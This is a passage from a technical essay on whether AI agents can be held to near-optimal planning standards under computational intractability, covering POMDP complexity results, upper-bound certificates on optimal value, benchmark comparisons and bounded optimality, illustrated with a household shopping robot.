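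Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that exact planning is PSPACE-hard even when the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2 at every step. The proof relies on the chance that the agent never sees the state, which is about 10⁻³⁰ over 100 steps. But these POMDPs are decodable with ρ = 1/2, so planning takes only quasipolynomial time if a near-optimal policy is enough.

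Some planning problems are easy because the agent needn't look ahead. Suppose a robot has ten leak detectors to place in a house. Each may be faulty, independently of the others, and the robot learns whether it works right after placing it. Utility is the number of pipes that working detectors cover. A greedy robot always picks the spot with the highest expected number of newly covered pipes, given what has worked so far. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause show in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) that the greedy policy achieves at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of OPT if no action has a negative expected gain and the expected gain from an action never rises as the agent learns more. Each greedy step closes, on average, at least a tenth of the remaining gap to OPT, so after ten steps the expected gap is at most 0.9¹⁰ of OPT, or about 35%.

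The fruit problem doesn't satisfy these conditions. Asking the owner a question lowers her utility by 1 and can raise it only through the purchase that follows, so a greedy robot would never ask.

The table gives the guarantee and the running time for each class. S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, H is the number of steps, and C is a constant.

| Class | Guarantee | Running time |
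|---|---|---|
| Networks of treewidth w | Exact | c^w × n |
| Networks without extreme probabilities, few observations | Relative error ε, with high probability | Polynomial |
| At most m states per observation | Additive error ε | Polynomial for fixed m |
| Small covering number | Near-optimal value, to a chosen accuracy | Polynomial in the covering number |
| γ-observable POMDPs | Additive error ε | H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴) |
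| ρ-decodable POMDPs | Additive error ε | About (AOSH/ε)^(C log(H/ε)/ρ) |
| Adaptively submodular problems | At least (1 − 1/e) × OPT | Polynomial, if expected gains are easy to compute |

### Approximation or restriction?

Cognitive scientists have long argued about whether intractability matters in practice, because people make good inferences in seconds on problems that are formally NP-hard. Many Bayesian modellers of the mind reply that it only approximates the right answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability". Even finding an explanation whose probability is at least q is NP-hard, for any q between 0 and 1. An approximation algorithm that runs fast and does well in a modeller's simulations must be benefiting from some property of the inputs.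 Kwisthout and colleagues want modellers to identify that property, and give bounded treewidth as an example.

One defence of the Bayesian models, proposed by Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and others, is that the mind draws a few samples from the posterior instead of computing it. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2009 that a few samples are often enough for a good decision. For example, if the posterior probability of apples is 0.9, a robot that always buys apples is right 90% of the time. A robot that draws one sample and buys the fruit it names is right 82% of the time, and one that follows the majority of three samples is right almost 88% of the time.

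Kwisthout and van Rooij reply that deciding by a majority of samples is still intractable in general. When two options are almost tied, the number of samples needed to tell them apart can grow exponentially. This matters to a psychologist predicting which answer people give, but it matters less under an expected-utility standard, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal options loses little unless a rare outcome has very high stakes. The more serious obstacle is that an agent may have no efficient way to draw the samples, as in the bet on X.

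Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend the models differently. They say that people behave as if they had made the optimal calculation, without making it. A bird can fly without knowing any aerodynamics, and a person needs only algorithms that work, not a proof that they work. Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things that "as if" could mean:

- The brain gets the answer by some physical means other than computation. They reply that no known physical system solves NP-hard problems efficiently, despite claims about soap bubbles and folding proteins.
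- The computation is unconscious, or takes place in a neural network. NP-hardness applies to these too.
- Evolution or learning did the work in advance. But people understand sentences and scenes that nobody has met before, and evolution can't have stored an answer for each of them.
- People use heuristics, with no limit on the error. Then the heuristic describes what people do, and the optimal function doesn't.
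- People approximate the optimum within some limit. That is often NP-hard as well.

Oaksford and Chater had already granted part of this in 1998, when they wrote that heuristics may gain speed by giving up some reliability. In an account of human thought, they thereby concede that people don't compute the optimal function. A principal has less reason to object, because she wants good results, and a heuristic's failures on problems she never has don't affect her. She does need to know on which problems it is reliable, and here the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Van Rooij and colleagues propose reading "as if" to mean that people match the optimal function within a normal range of inputs and may depart from it outside that range.

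Some problems become tractable only when the agent approximates as well as restricting the inputs. Kwisthout and van Rooij study an agent that looks for the explanation that is best under the largest number of settings of the variables it hasn't observed. Their algorithm picks settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. If 90% of the settings favour one explanation, such as a flat battery, the majority of 25 draws is wrong about once in six million tries. If only 51% do, it takes more than 13,000 draws to get the error down to 1%. The algorithm is efficient on networks of low treewidth in which few settings change the answer, while exact computation is intractable even there. They conclude that approximation does help, but doesn't make every intractable problem tractable.

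They also say that anyone who claims tractability through approximation should define the approximation exactly, list the quantities that are small in real situations, prove that the problem is tractable when those quantities are small, and give evidence that they really are small. The evidence is the weakest part of their own example, because they know of no study confirming that, in people's beliefs, only a few settings change the answer.

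### Limiting the standard to a class

We can put such a restriction into the standard itself by requiring near-optimal value only on problems in a stated class. If the class allows at most m states per observation, for some fixed m, the criterion is achievable. It is also nontrivial, because the fruit problem belongs to the class with m = 2, and an additive guarantee with ε = 1 requires the robot to ask rather than toss a coin. The results on observable and decodable POMDPs fall just short of this because they give quasipolynomial rather than polynomial time.

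Someone must then show that the principal's problems belong to the class. For some conditions this is easy to check on paper. Dobson and colleagues show that linear programming can efficiently find the largest ρ for which a POMDP is decodable, whereas computing the largest γ for which it is observable is NP-hard. But such a check applies only to the agent's model, and a designer can get any model to pass by simplifying it. If a robot's model includes only two possible wishes, apples and oranges, the robot can plan almost perfectly by its own beliefs, and so meet the standard, while buying fruit for an owner who wanted bread.

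A simpler model may predict better as well as being easier to use. Kwisthout and van Rooij cite evidence that limiting treewidth when a program learns a network from data prevents overfitting. The designer can also change the agent's situation instead of the model. Golowich and colleagues point out that we often can't change how a system behaves, but we may be able to add or improve sensors, which increases γ.

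A small change in what the principal asks for can move a problem out of an easy class. Suppose the agent sees the full state, but the principal isn't sure which of several models is right and wants one policy that does as well as possible in the worst of them. Bovy and colleagues report that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even though each model is easy to solve by itself.

The standard also has to specify what it requires of the agent outside the class, because hard problems also arise in the home. Suppose the owner has encrypted a disk of family photographs and forgotten the password. The data on the disk are usually enough to determine the key, so an agent that could draw every consequence of what it observes would open the disk, and OPT is high. A robot that tries a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. Cryptographers designed the encryption to make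 this search impractical, and nobody would call the robot misaligned for failing.

A reasonable rule for problems outside the class is that the agent must at least match the baseline and tell the principal that it can't promise more. An efficient agent can follow this rule if it can efficiently check whether a problem is in the class and match the baseline. But the rule makes the agent's obligation depend heavily on where the class ends. If the standard requires ρ to be at least 0.1, the agent must achieve near-optimal value when ρ is 0.1 but only has to match the baseline when ρ is 0.099, though the two problems take nearly the same time to solve.

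### Averages over problems

Another way to leave out freak cases is to judge the agent on the problems it is likely to meet. Let D be a probability distribution over problems. An average-case criterion could require that

E[OPT − V] ≤ ε,

where the expectation is over problems drawn from D, or that the shortfall exceeds ε on at most 1% of draws.

This can make a hard problem easy. Poole's *Average-case analysis of a search algorithm for estimating prior and posterior probabilities* studies networks whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as in diagnosing a machine that usually works. His algorithm can stop at any point and report an estimate with a limit on its error. Suppose a furnace has 100 parts, each of which fails independently with probability 0.001. There are about 10³⁰ possible combinations of faults, but the 5,051 combinations with at most two faults have a total probability of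 0.99985. Even after the robot learns that some part has failed, ignoring all the other combinations changes its probabilities by less than 0.002. Dagum and Luby, by contrast, need probabilities that aren't extreme, so whether probabilities are extreme doesn't determine in general whether inference is easy or hard.

The choice of D can also make the criterion trivial. Suppose we draw the formula in the bet on X at random, with 200 variables and 2,000 clauses. A given setting satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)²⁰⁰⁰, and there are 2²⁰⁰ settings, so the chance that the formula is satisfiable is less than 1 in 10⁵⁵. A robot that always predicts 0 is practically certain to win without looking at the formula. With 400 clauses, nearly every random formula is satisfiable, and a robot that always predicts 1 does almost as well. For other distributions, the criterion may be too hard to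 meet. A program can multiply two random 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. If the owner gets a utility of 1 for the two primes and 0 otherwise, OPT is 1 on every draw, and no known efficient agent achieves more than a tiny fraction of it.

Averaging over problems is the same as treating them as one large problem in which the task is first drawn at random and the agent sees which one it is. The average shortfall is the ordinary shortfall OPT − V of this larger problem. So an average-case criterion, like any tolerance on a policy as a whole, allows complete failure on rare tasks, such as emergencies.

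D is also hard to specify for a household robot. The tasks it gets next year depend on what its owner comes to trust it with, which depends on how it does this year. A robot that handles shopping well may soon be managing its owner's savings, a task the original D hardly included.

### What success on sampled tasks shows

Many AI systems now succeed on a large share of the tasks evaluators set them, including some tasks of kinds that are NP-hard in general. For example, deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, yet Dobson and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a special case of their planning theorem, which they then extended and simplified. Worst-case hardness didn't prevent this, since mathematicians don't choose their questions to be as hard as possible for a given program.

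A high success rate can show that an agent is near-optimal even when OPT is unknown. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, so OPT is at most 1. If an agent succeeds on 98% of tasks, its average value is 0.98 and its average shortfall is at most 0.02. A 40% success rate is much less informative, because the average shortfall could be as large as 0.6, or zero if the other tasks were impossible. Finding out which requires a way to measure the shortfall on a single problem.

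A high success rate shows that an agent approximately maximizes the principal's expected utility only if evaluators draw the tasks from the distribution the principal cares about and no failure has negative utility. Tasks that a computer can mark automatically may not be typical of that distribution. And an agent that succeeds at 98% of tasks can still have terrible expected utility if its failures do enough harm.

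The number of tasks tested limits how low a failure rate evaluators can establish. If an agent succeeds on all 1,000 tasks in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows about 30 failures in the next 10,000 tasks. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails less than once in a million tasks, evaluators would need about three million tasks without a failure.

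Testing an agent on randomly drawn tasks doesn't protect the principal from someone who can choose the tasks it faces. Suppose a dishonest shop learns that the principal's robot misjudges one kind of discount, which appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary offers. The discount is so rare that the robot may have passed every test the principal ran. The shop can put that discount on everything it sells, and the robot will misjudge every offer the shop makes.

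## Can anyone check how far an agent falls short of the optimum?

To measure an agent's shortfall on a single problem, an evaluator has to compare the agent's value, V, with OPT, the highest value any policy could achieve. Computing OPT exactly may be as hard for the evaluator as for the agent, but an upper bound U on OPT is enough to limit the shortfall, which is then at most U − V. This certificate covers only that problem but, unlike an average-case criterion, requires no assumption about which problems are typical.

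Simulation gives an estimate of V. Since the standard uses the agent's own probabilities, the simulator has to draw from those. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest total utility that a run can have. To estimate V to within e with confidence 1 − α, it is enough to average

n = R² ln(2/α) / (2e²)

independent runs. If utility lies between 0 and 1, an estimate within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, however many states the POMDP has. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, simulated a robot in a maze of 20 rooms, where reaching and recognizing a target room earns 150 points. With 2,000 runs of 60 steps each, the estimates of the average score had a margin of error of about 2 points.

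Poupart (2013) notes in *POMDP Bounds* that lower bounds on OPT are easy to obtain, because the value of any policy is a lower bound. An upper bound is harder to establish because it has to hold for every policy, including those nobody has thought of.

### Agents that see too much

The usual method is to give an imaginary agent an advantage that makes its problem easier to solve. If it sees the true state at every step, for example, an efficient algorithm can find its best policy. The imaginary agent could ignore the extra information and act like a real one, so its optimal value is at least OPT. In the fruit problem, it would know which fruit the owner wants and earn 10. The robot that asks once earns 8, so this bound shows that the robot is within 2 of optimal, although its true shortfall is 0.

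A principal can check this kind of bound without trusting whoever computed it. The certificate for a task with discounting lists a number v(s) for each state s. It is valid if, for every state and action, v(s) is at least the immediate reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states. Checking these inequalities takes a few arithmetic operations for each entry in the POMDP's tables.

The bound can be useless when information is valuable. One example is the tiger problem, a standard test that Anthony Cassandra, Leslie Kaelbling and Michael Littman published in 1994. An agent faces two closed doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door without the tiger and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Whenever the agent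 opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door.

Suppose there are two steps. Opening a door at once has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5,

which is still worse than paying 1 to listen again. The best policy is to listen twice, so OPT is −2. An agent that sees the tiger opens the safe door both times and earns 20. This bound certifies only that the optimal agent is within 22 of optimal. A poor agent that listens once and then opens a door earns −7.5, and the bound certifies that it is within 27.5. The true shortfalls are 0 and 5.5, but on this evidence the optimal agent could be 22 short.

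We can get tighter bounds by giving the imaginary agent less information:

- The QMDP bound requires it to choose its first action with only the real agent's belief. From then on, it sees the state.
- The fast informed bound lets it see each state one step late.
- The tighter informed bound, from Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, lets it see each state two steps late.

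Hauskrecht proves that the fast informed bound is never above the QMDP bound, which is never above the fully observed one. For a fixed discount factor, computing any of them to a fixed accuracy takes polynomial time. The table shows the bounds for the two-step tiger problem and for a version that never ends and has a discount factor of 0.95.

| Upper bound | Two steps | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|
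| Fully observed | 20 | 200 |
| QMDP | 9 | 189 |
| Fast informed | 9 | 87.2 |
| Tighter informed | −2 | 49.6 |
| Optimal value | −2 | 19.4 |

When the problem lasts two steps, seeing the state one step late is as good as seeing it at once, because the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens. The imaginary agent loses 1 by listening, learns where the tiger is, and then gains 10. With a delay of two steps, it learns nothing extra before its last action, so the bound is exact. In the endless version, the delay matters each time the tiger moves, but even the tighter informed bound is more than twice the optimal value.

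These bounds can also be loose because the imaginary agent gains by waiting for information that a real agent never gets. In an example from Krale and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states it is in. It can also wait, which switches the state with probability 0.2, but it never observes anything. The best policy is to guess at once, which earns 0.5 on average. Under the QMDP assumption, waiting one step reveals the state, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the bound is 0.95.

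### Charging for information

Another approach lets the imaginary agent know all the random events in advance but penalizes it for using that knowledge. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) develop this method in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. The evaluator draws the random events, finds the sequence of actions with the highest utility after subtracting the penalty, and averages the result over many draws. The penalty must average zero or less for any policy that uses only the information a real agent has. It therefore doesn't lower the average utility of any real policy, so the result is still an upper bound on OPT.

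Without a penalty, the bound is often loose because perfect information is "quite valuable" in many problems, as Balseiro and Brown (2019) note in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*. In the two-step tiger problem, perfect information is worth 22.

A suitable penalty removes this advantage. Whenever the imaginary agent opens a door, we subtract the difference between what it receives and what a real agent with the same history would expect to receive. If it opens the safe door at once, it receives 10 and we subtract 55, which leaves −45. If it opens the tiger's door at once, it loses 100 and we add 55, which also leaves −45. After listening once, it gets −6.5 from the door that seems safe and −83.5 from the other, wherever the tiger is. Its best option is to listen twice, so the bound is −2, which equals OPT.

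In longer problems, the agent may also benefit from knowing what it will learn later, and the penalty has to offset that advantage too. Brown and colleagues prove that a penalty can make the bound exact. But the ideal penalty depends on the optimal value after every possible history, which is what the evaluator was trying to avoid computing. In practice, evaluators approximate these values. In inventory control and option pricing problems that were difficult to solve exactly, Brown and colleagues obtained tight bounds with relatively little extra computation.

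### Narrowing the gap from both sides

Some POMDP solvers improve a policy and an upper bound on the optimal value together. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes HSVI2, a solver from 2005 that keeps both a lower and an upper bound for each belief. It explores one path at a time from the starting belief, taking the action with the highest upper bound at each step and then following the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. On the way back, it recomputes both bounds at each belief. When the gap at the starting belief is at most ε, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum.

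Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) introduced SARSOP, which works similarly but concentrates on beliefs that an optimal policy is likely to reach. They point out that finding one good action immediately raises the lower bound at a belief. But finding the best action isn't enough to lower the upper bound, because the solver also has to show that no other action could do better.

Krale and colleagues ran SARSOP for an hour on each of several standard problems. The table gives the results when SARSOP started from the tighter informed bound. The last column shows the smallest ε for which the two bounds prove a multiplicative guarantee.

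| Problem | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TigerGrid | 36 | 2.28 | 2.46 | 0.07 |
| Hallway1 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| Hallway2 | 92 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 12,545 | 21.81 | 24.98 | 0.13 |
| Tag | 842 | −10.82 | −6.69 | None |

RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, has more than a hundred times as many states as Hallway2 but a much better certificate. The rover always knows where it is, and only the value of the rocks is hidden. In Tag, a robot chases a moving target. The optimal value in Tag is negative, so a multiplicative guarantee makes no sense, but the policy's value is at most 4.13 below the optimum.

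A policy may be near-optimal even when the gap is large. On Hallway2, Smith and Simmons report that HSVI2 quickly found an apparently near-optimal policy while its bounds remained loose. The certificate also depends on how the evaluator computes U. When SARSOP started from the fast informed bound instead, it found a policy for Tag with the same value, −10.82, but could certify only that the policy was within 4.53 of optimal.

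Many planners for larger POMDPs provide no certificate. Krale and colleagues note that these planners often give a statistical lower bound but typically can't find an upper bound. They argue that certification may be essential in safety-critical work, such as planning medical treatment or flight paths.

### When no good bound is available

No efficient method can find a good upper bound on the optimal value, OPT, for every POMDP, unless P equals PSPACE. Suppose a method always returned a bound U between OPT and OPT/(1 − ε) for POMDPs without negative rewards. Then (1 − ε) × U would lie between (1 − ε) × OPT and OPT, and Lusena and colleagues proved that computing such a number is PSPACE-hard.

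The robot in the empty house earns 1 only if every guest leaves satisfied. An imaginary robot that saw each wish could satisfy every guest, so the fully observed bound is 1 for every list of wishes. Now suppose the real robot almost never satisfies them all, so it earns close to 0. If some combination of settings satisfies every wish, OPT is 1 and the robot has failed badly. If no combination does and the list of wishes is long, OPT is itself almost 0 and the robot is almost exactly optimal. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the bound and the robot's earnings, because both are about the same in each case.

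Proving that a good policy exists can be much easier than proving that none does. A list of settings that satisfies every wish proves that OPT is 1, and anyone can check it quickly. Proving that OPT is below 1 requires showing that every combination of settings fails at least one wish. Most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of this by any method. A designer who hard-coded the best settings for such a formula might still be unable to give the robot's owner a proof of optimality that the owner could check in a reasonable time.

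A principal could require agents to provide a certificate with every plan. Any agent could comply by offering a very loose bound, so she would also have to limit the gap. She would then reject some optimal agents because nobody could prove that they were optimal.

### Comparing with people and other systems

Most AI agents don't come with a table of states and probabilities, so to compute an upper bound, an evaluator would have to write a model of the task, and the bound would hold only for that model. Evaluators usually compare an agent with people or with the best known system. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, compared a simulated human using their Minecraft assistant to one working alone.

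Researchers who build POMDP solvers often do the same. Kurniawati and colleagues used long preliminary runs to estimate roughly what an optimal policy would earn, then compared how quickly SARSOP and HSVI2 approached that level. In one task, a robot had to cross an area where floods had damaged some of the bridges. SARSOP found a policy worth about 1.58 million, while HSVI2's policy after two hours was worth about 1.43 million, or 91% as much. The 91% is a share of the best known value rather than of OPT, so if SARSOP didn't exist, the same HSVI2 policy might have counted as 100%.

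Let H be the value that the person or rival system achieves. The agent's shortfall is

OPT − V = (OPT − H) + (H − V),

and a comparison measures only H − V. If the agent could have followed the rival's policy, OPT is at least H, so an agent that earns less than H − ε has failed the additive standard. But an agent that matches its rival may still be far from optimal. In the two-step tiger problem, an agent that matches a person who listens twice is optimal. If the person listens once and then opens a door, an agent that matches them is 5.5 short.

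People may also have information that the agent lacks. The owner in the fruit problem knows what she wants, so if she does her own shopping she gets 10, while the best possible robot gets 8. Evaluators sometimes report a human-normalized score,

(V − B) / (H − B),

where B is the baseline. With a coin toss as the baseline, the robot that asks once scores (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6, although it is optimal given what it knows. A designer who took the missing 0.4 for bad planning might spend months on a better planner, which couldn't raise the score at all. A way to learn the owner's tastes could.

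For some decisions, comparing the available agents is more useful than knowing ε. A principal choosing between a robot and a human assistant needs to know which will serve her better and what each costs, and the value of a policy that neither can find doesn't affect that choice. But a score relative to the best known system changes whenever someone builds a better one. A robot that ranks first this year may rank last next year, even if its policy, its tasks and its shortfall from OPT haven't changed.

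## Can the agent be held to the best that its computing budget allows?

We could compare the agent with every program its machine could run, including programs nobody has written, rather than with the best known system. The agent would then have to achieve as much expected utility for its principal as the best of these programs, which may be less than the best policy would achieve.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this property bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, and let E be a collection of environments that the agent may face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility that program l earns when it runs on M in these environments. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

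V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E)

for every program l that M can run.

The definition accounts for thinking time because the world keeps changing while a program runs. In tournament chess, a program that searches every line of play to the end would choose a perfect move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the highest expected score under tournament rules and is therefore bounded-optimal, though nobody knows which one it is.

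A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to compute probabilities, represent the principal's utility, or satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The last point matters because Camara shows that efficient agents may have to violate those axioms to choose well.

### When thinking has a cost

Suppose the household robot has to fill a basket from a shop that sells 20 goods while its owner waits. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible baskets, and the robot can compute the expected utility of 10,000 baskets a second. It could run any of three programs:

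- Full search computes the expected utility of every basket and buys the best one, which is worth 10. This takes about 105 seconds.
- The greedy program starts with an empty basket and keeps adding the good that raises expected utility most. It evaluates at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 baskets, which takes 0.021 seconds, and its basket is worth 9.
- The random program takes almost no time, and its basket is worth 5 on average.

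Suppose the owner loses a constant amount of utility, c, for each second she waits. Russell and Subramanian prove that the agent then does best by running the single procedure with the highest q − c × t, where q is the value of the procedure's decision and t is its running time.

| Cost per second | Full search | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.90 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 7.90 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
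| 200 | −20,961 | 4.80 | 5.00 |

The greedy program beats full search when c is above about 0.0095. Which program is best also depends on the hardware. On a machine ten times faster, with c = 0.02, full search takes 10.5 seconds and is worth 9.79, so it is again the best of the three.

The cost c has to be the owner's, because if the robot could choose c, it could set it at 200, buy goods at random and still count as optimal.

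### When nobody knows the deadline

With a known deadline, the best program runs the best procedure that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run several procedures in turn and use the best result available when time runs out. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running only the third procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first and then the second is worth

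0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25,

and no other sequence does better.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. When letters arrived about six times a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

The best sequence may change with the deadlines or the speed of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

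V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, and V* is the lowest value the program earns in any environment of complexity n. The program needs only a faster machine to do as well as any rival.

One program can meet this standard whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the example, no procedure finishes within 1 second, the first procedure is best for 2 and for 4 seconds, and the third is best for 8. The combined program therefore runs the first procedure twice and then the third. On a machine four times faster, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7.

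A factor of 4 is always enough if each program in the series is the best for its deadline. Suppose a rival program produces its result after t seconds, where t is between 4 and 8. The program for the 8-second deadline produces a result at least as good, and the combined program finishes running that program within 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, which is less than 4t. The same argument works for other values of t.

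The combined program also needs something to stop it. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. If the answer instead loses value at a steady rate, Russell and Subramanian have the program stop when its answer reaches a set quality, called the aspiration level. Whoever sets that level has to know in advance what quality the best program for that rate of loss would reach.

A guarantee about a program's performance on a faster machine may be of little use to a principal who owns a slower one. In the example, the combined program earns 0.16 on the original machine, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence. With a fixed deadline, the loss can be total. Suppose a robot has 10 seconds to shut off a gas leak, and its program takes 15 seconds to find the right valve. The robot always fails, but it would always succeed on a machine twice as fast, so it meets the asymptotic standard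 with k = 2.

A large enough k also makes the standard easy to meet without any insight into the problem. If answers are quick to check, a program can divide its time equally among all programs of up to 1,000 bits and check whatever they return. This search is slower than the best of those programs by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰¹, or 10³⁰¹, which is still a constant. Leonid Levin described a more refined search of this kind in 1973. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous, so a principal who adopts the standard should set a limit on k.

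### A best program exists, but who can find it?

A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs. At least one of them is as good as any other, so bounded optimality can be met in principle. The standard is also nontrivial whenever some program on the machine beats the baseline. In the problem of the wishes about lamps, for instance, an efficient program does slightly better than tossing a coin, so a robot that tosses coins fails the standard.

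How much the standard demands depends on E. In the example of the owner who has forgotten the password to her encrypted photographs, E might contain only her disk. One program that the robot could run then has the correct 128-bit key written into it and opens the disk at once. A bounded-optimal robot must also open the disk at once, although a designer could find that program only by guessing the key. If E instead contains many disks with random keys, a stored key almost never helps, and a robot that gives up loses almost nothing. Sanmay Das considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design but concedes that it isn't obvious which problems to include.

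Finding the best program can be as hard as the original problem. In the empty house, a short program that plays back the right switch settings reaches OPT, so the bounded-optimal robot must reach it too, although no efficient method can find those settings unless P equals NP. Where no small program comes close to OPT, the best small program is still hard to find, by Mundhenk's result on small policies. Das concludes that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be impossible, because the design problem is itself intractable.

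Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by starting from a list of procedures with known qualities and running times. An algorithm can then find the best sequence in time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. They also allow for procedures learned from examples. If each is within ε of the best procedure with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε′ of the truth, the resulting agent falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε′. But such learning is possible only for some kinds of procedure.

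### The search for good heuristics

Psychologists face a similar problem when they try to explain how people decide quickly. Gerd Gigerenzer and others hold that people use an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, which evolution and learning have fitted to people's surroundings. Each heuristic is easy to apply, but Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues asked in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019) how hard it is to find the right toolbox.

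In their model, a heuristic is a list of cues to check in order, each with an action. A robot's heuristic might be to call the fire brigade if the smoke alarm is on, to close the front door if it is open, and otherwise to do nothing. Another list of cues determines which heuristic to use. The toolbox has a limited size, and its score is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action.

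Rich and colleagues prove that finding a toolbox with a score of at least s is NP-hard for every fixed s above 0, even when such a toolbox is guaranteed to exist.

Finding a good toolbox remains hard even if the environment changes slowly. Suppose an efficient method could repair a good toolbox whenever the environment gained one new event, action or situation. We could then start from a trivial environment, add one piece at a time, and end with a good toolbox for any environment. Finding such a toolbox is NP-hard, so repairing one is too. A change as small as the owner buying a new kitchen appliance may therefore force a designer to replace a robot's whole program.

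In the result for low values of s, the threshold s is a fixed score, not a fraction of the best possible score, so the result doesn't prove that even rough approximation is hard. Suppose it is hard to find a toolbox that acts satisfactorily in all of 100 situations. If we add 9,900 situations in which no action is satisfactory, the best possible score is 1%, and reaching it is as hard as before. A toolbox that handles 99 of the original situations would score 0.99%, and the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient way to find one. The theorem rules out efficiently guaranteeing any fixed level of success, but leaves open whether designers can efficiently guarantee, say, half the score of the best toolbox.

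*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to two other proposed designs for a mind. One consists of many specialized modules, and the other balances the quality of its decisions against the amount of thinking they take. For both, finding a design whose average performance reaches a fixed threshold is NP-hard. Finding a design that maximizes expected utility is easy, however, because a short program can try every combination of actions and possible situations. That program is usually far too slow to use. The full search for the shopping robot likewise takes only a few lines to write, but a fast program that chooses well may take years to discover.

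Rich and colleagues argue in the 2019 paper that luck doesn't explain evolution's success, just as we wouldn't explain 100 tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way. A principal has less reason to care whether a designer was lucky, since a good program serves her equally well however the designer found it, but she can't reasonably require designers to be lucky.

### Deciding how long to decide

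The robot could also choose its program for each trip. Suppose its owner is in a hurry on half of its trips, when c is 0.02, and relaxed on the other half, when c is 0.001. The robot can find out which by checking her calendar. If it always runs the greedy program, it earns 9.0. If it spends 5 seconds checking the calendar and then runs the better program for that trip, it earns about 9.4 on average. If the check takes a minute, the average drops to 8.8.

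So the robot should check only if checking is quick. But it may have to estimate how long a check would take, which also takes time, and it would first have to decide whether the estimate was worth making. Each decision about how to think seems to require another one before it.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximize expected utility while "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian object that working out how best to deliberate about a single decision is often harder than making the decision. They evaluate whole programs instead. A program may contain a fixed rule, such as always checking the calendar first, and it is bounded-optimal if no other program achieves higher utility on average. The robot follows the rule without asking whether it is worth following on this occasion. This spares the robot the regress of deliberating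 about how to deliberate, but its designer still has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They define the resource-rational heuristic for a situation as the one, among those a person's brain can carry out, with the highest value of

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used].

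Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, learning and cognitive development have mostly solved this problem for people, so they don't solve it when they face a decision. They add that these processes have limits too, so people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics and may not be perfectly resource-rational. For example, people who have to judge quickly which way a set of dots is moving tend to gather more evidence than would maximize their rate of reward.

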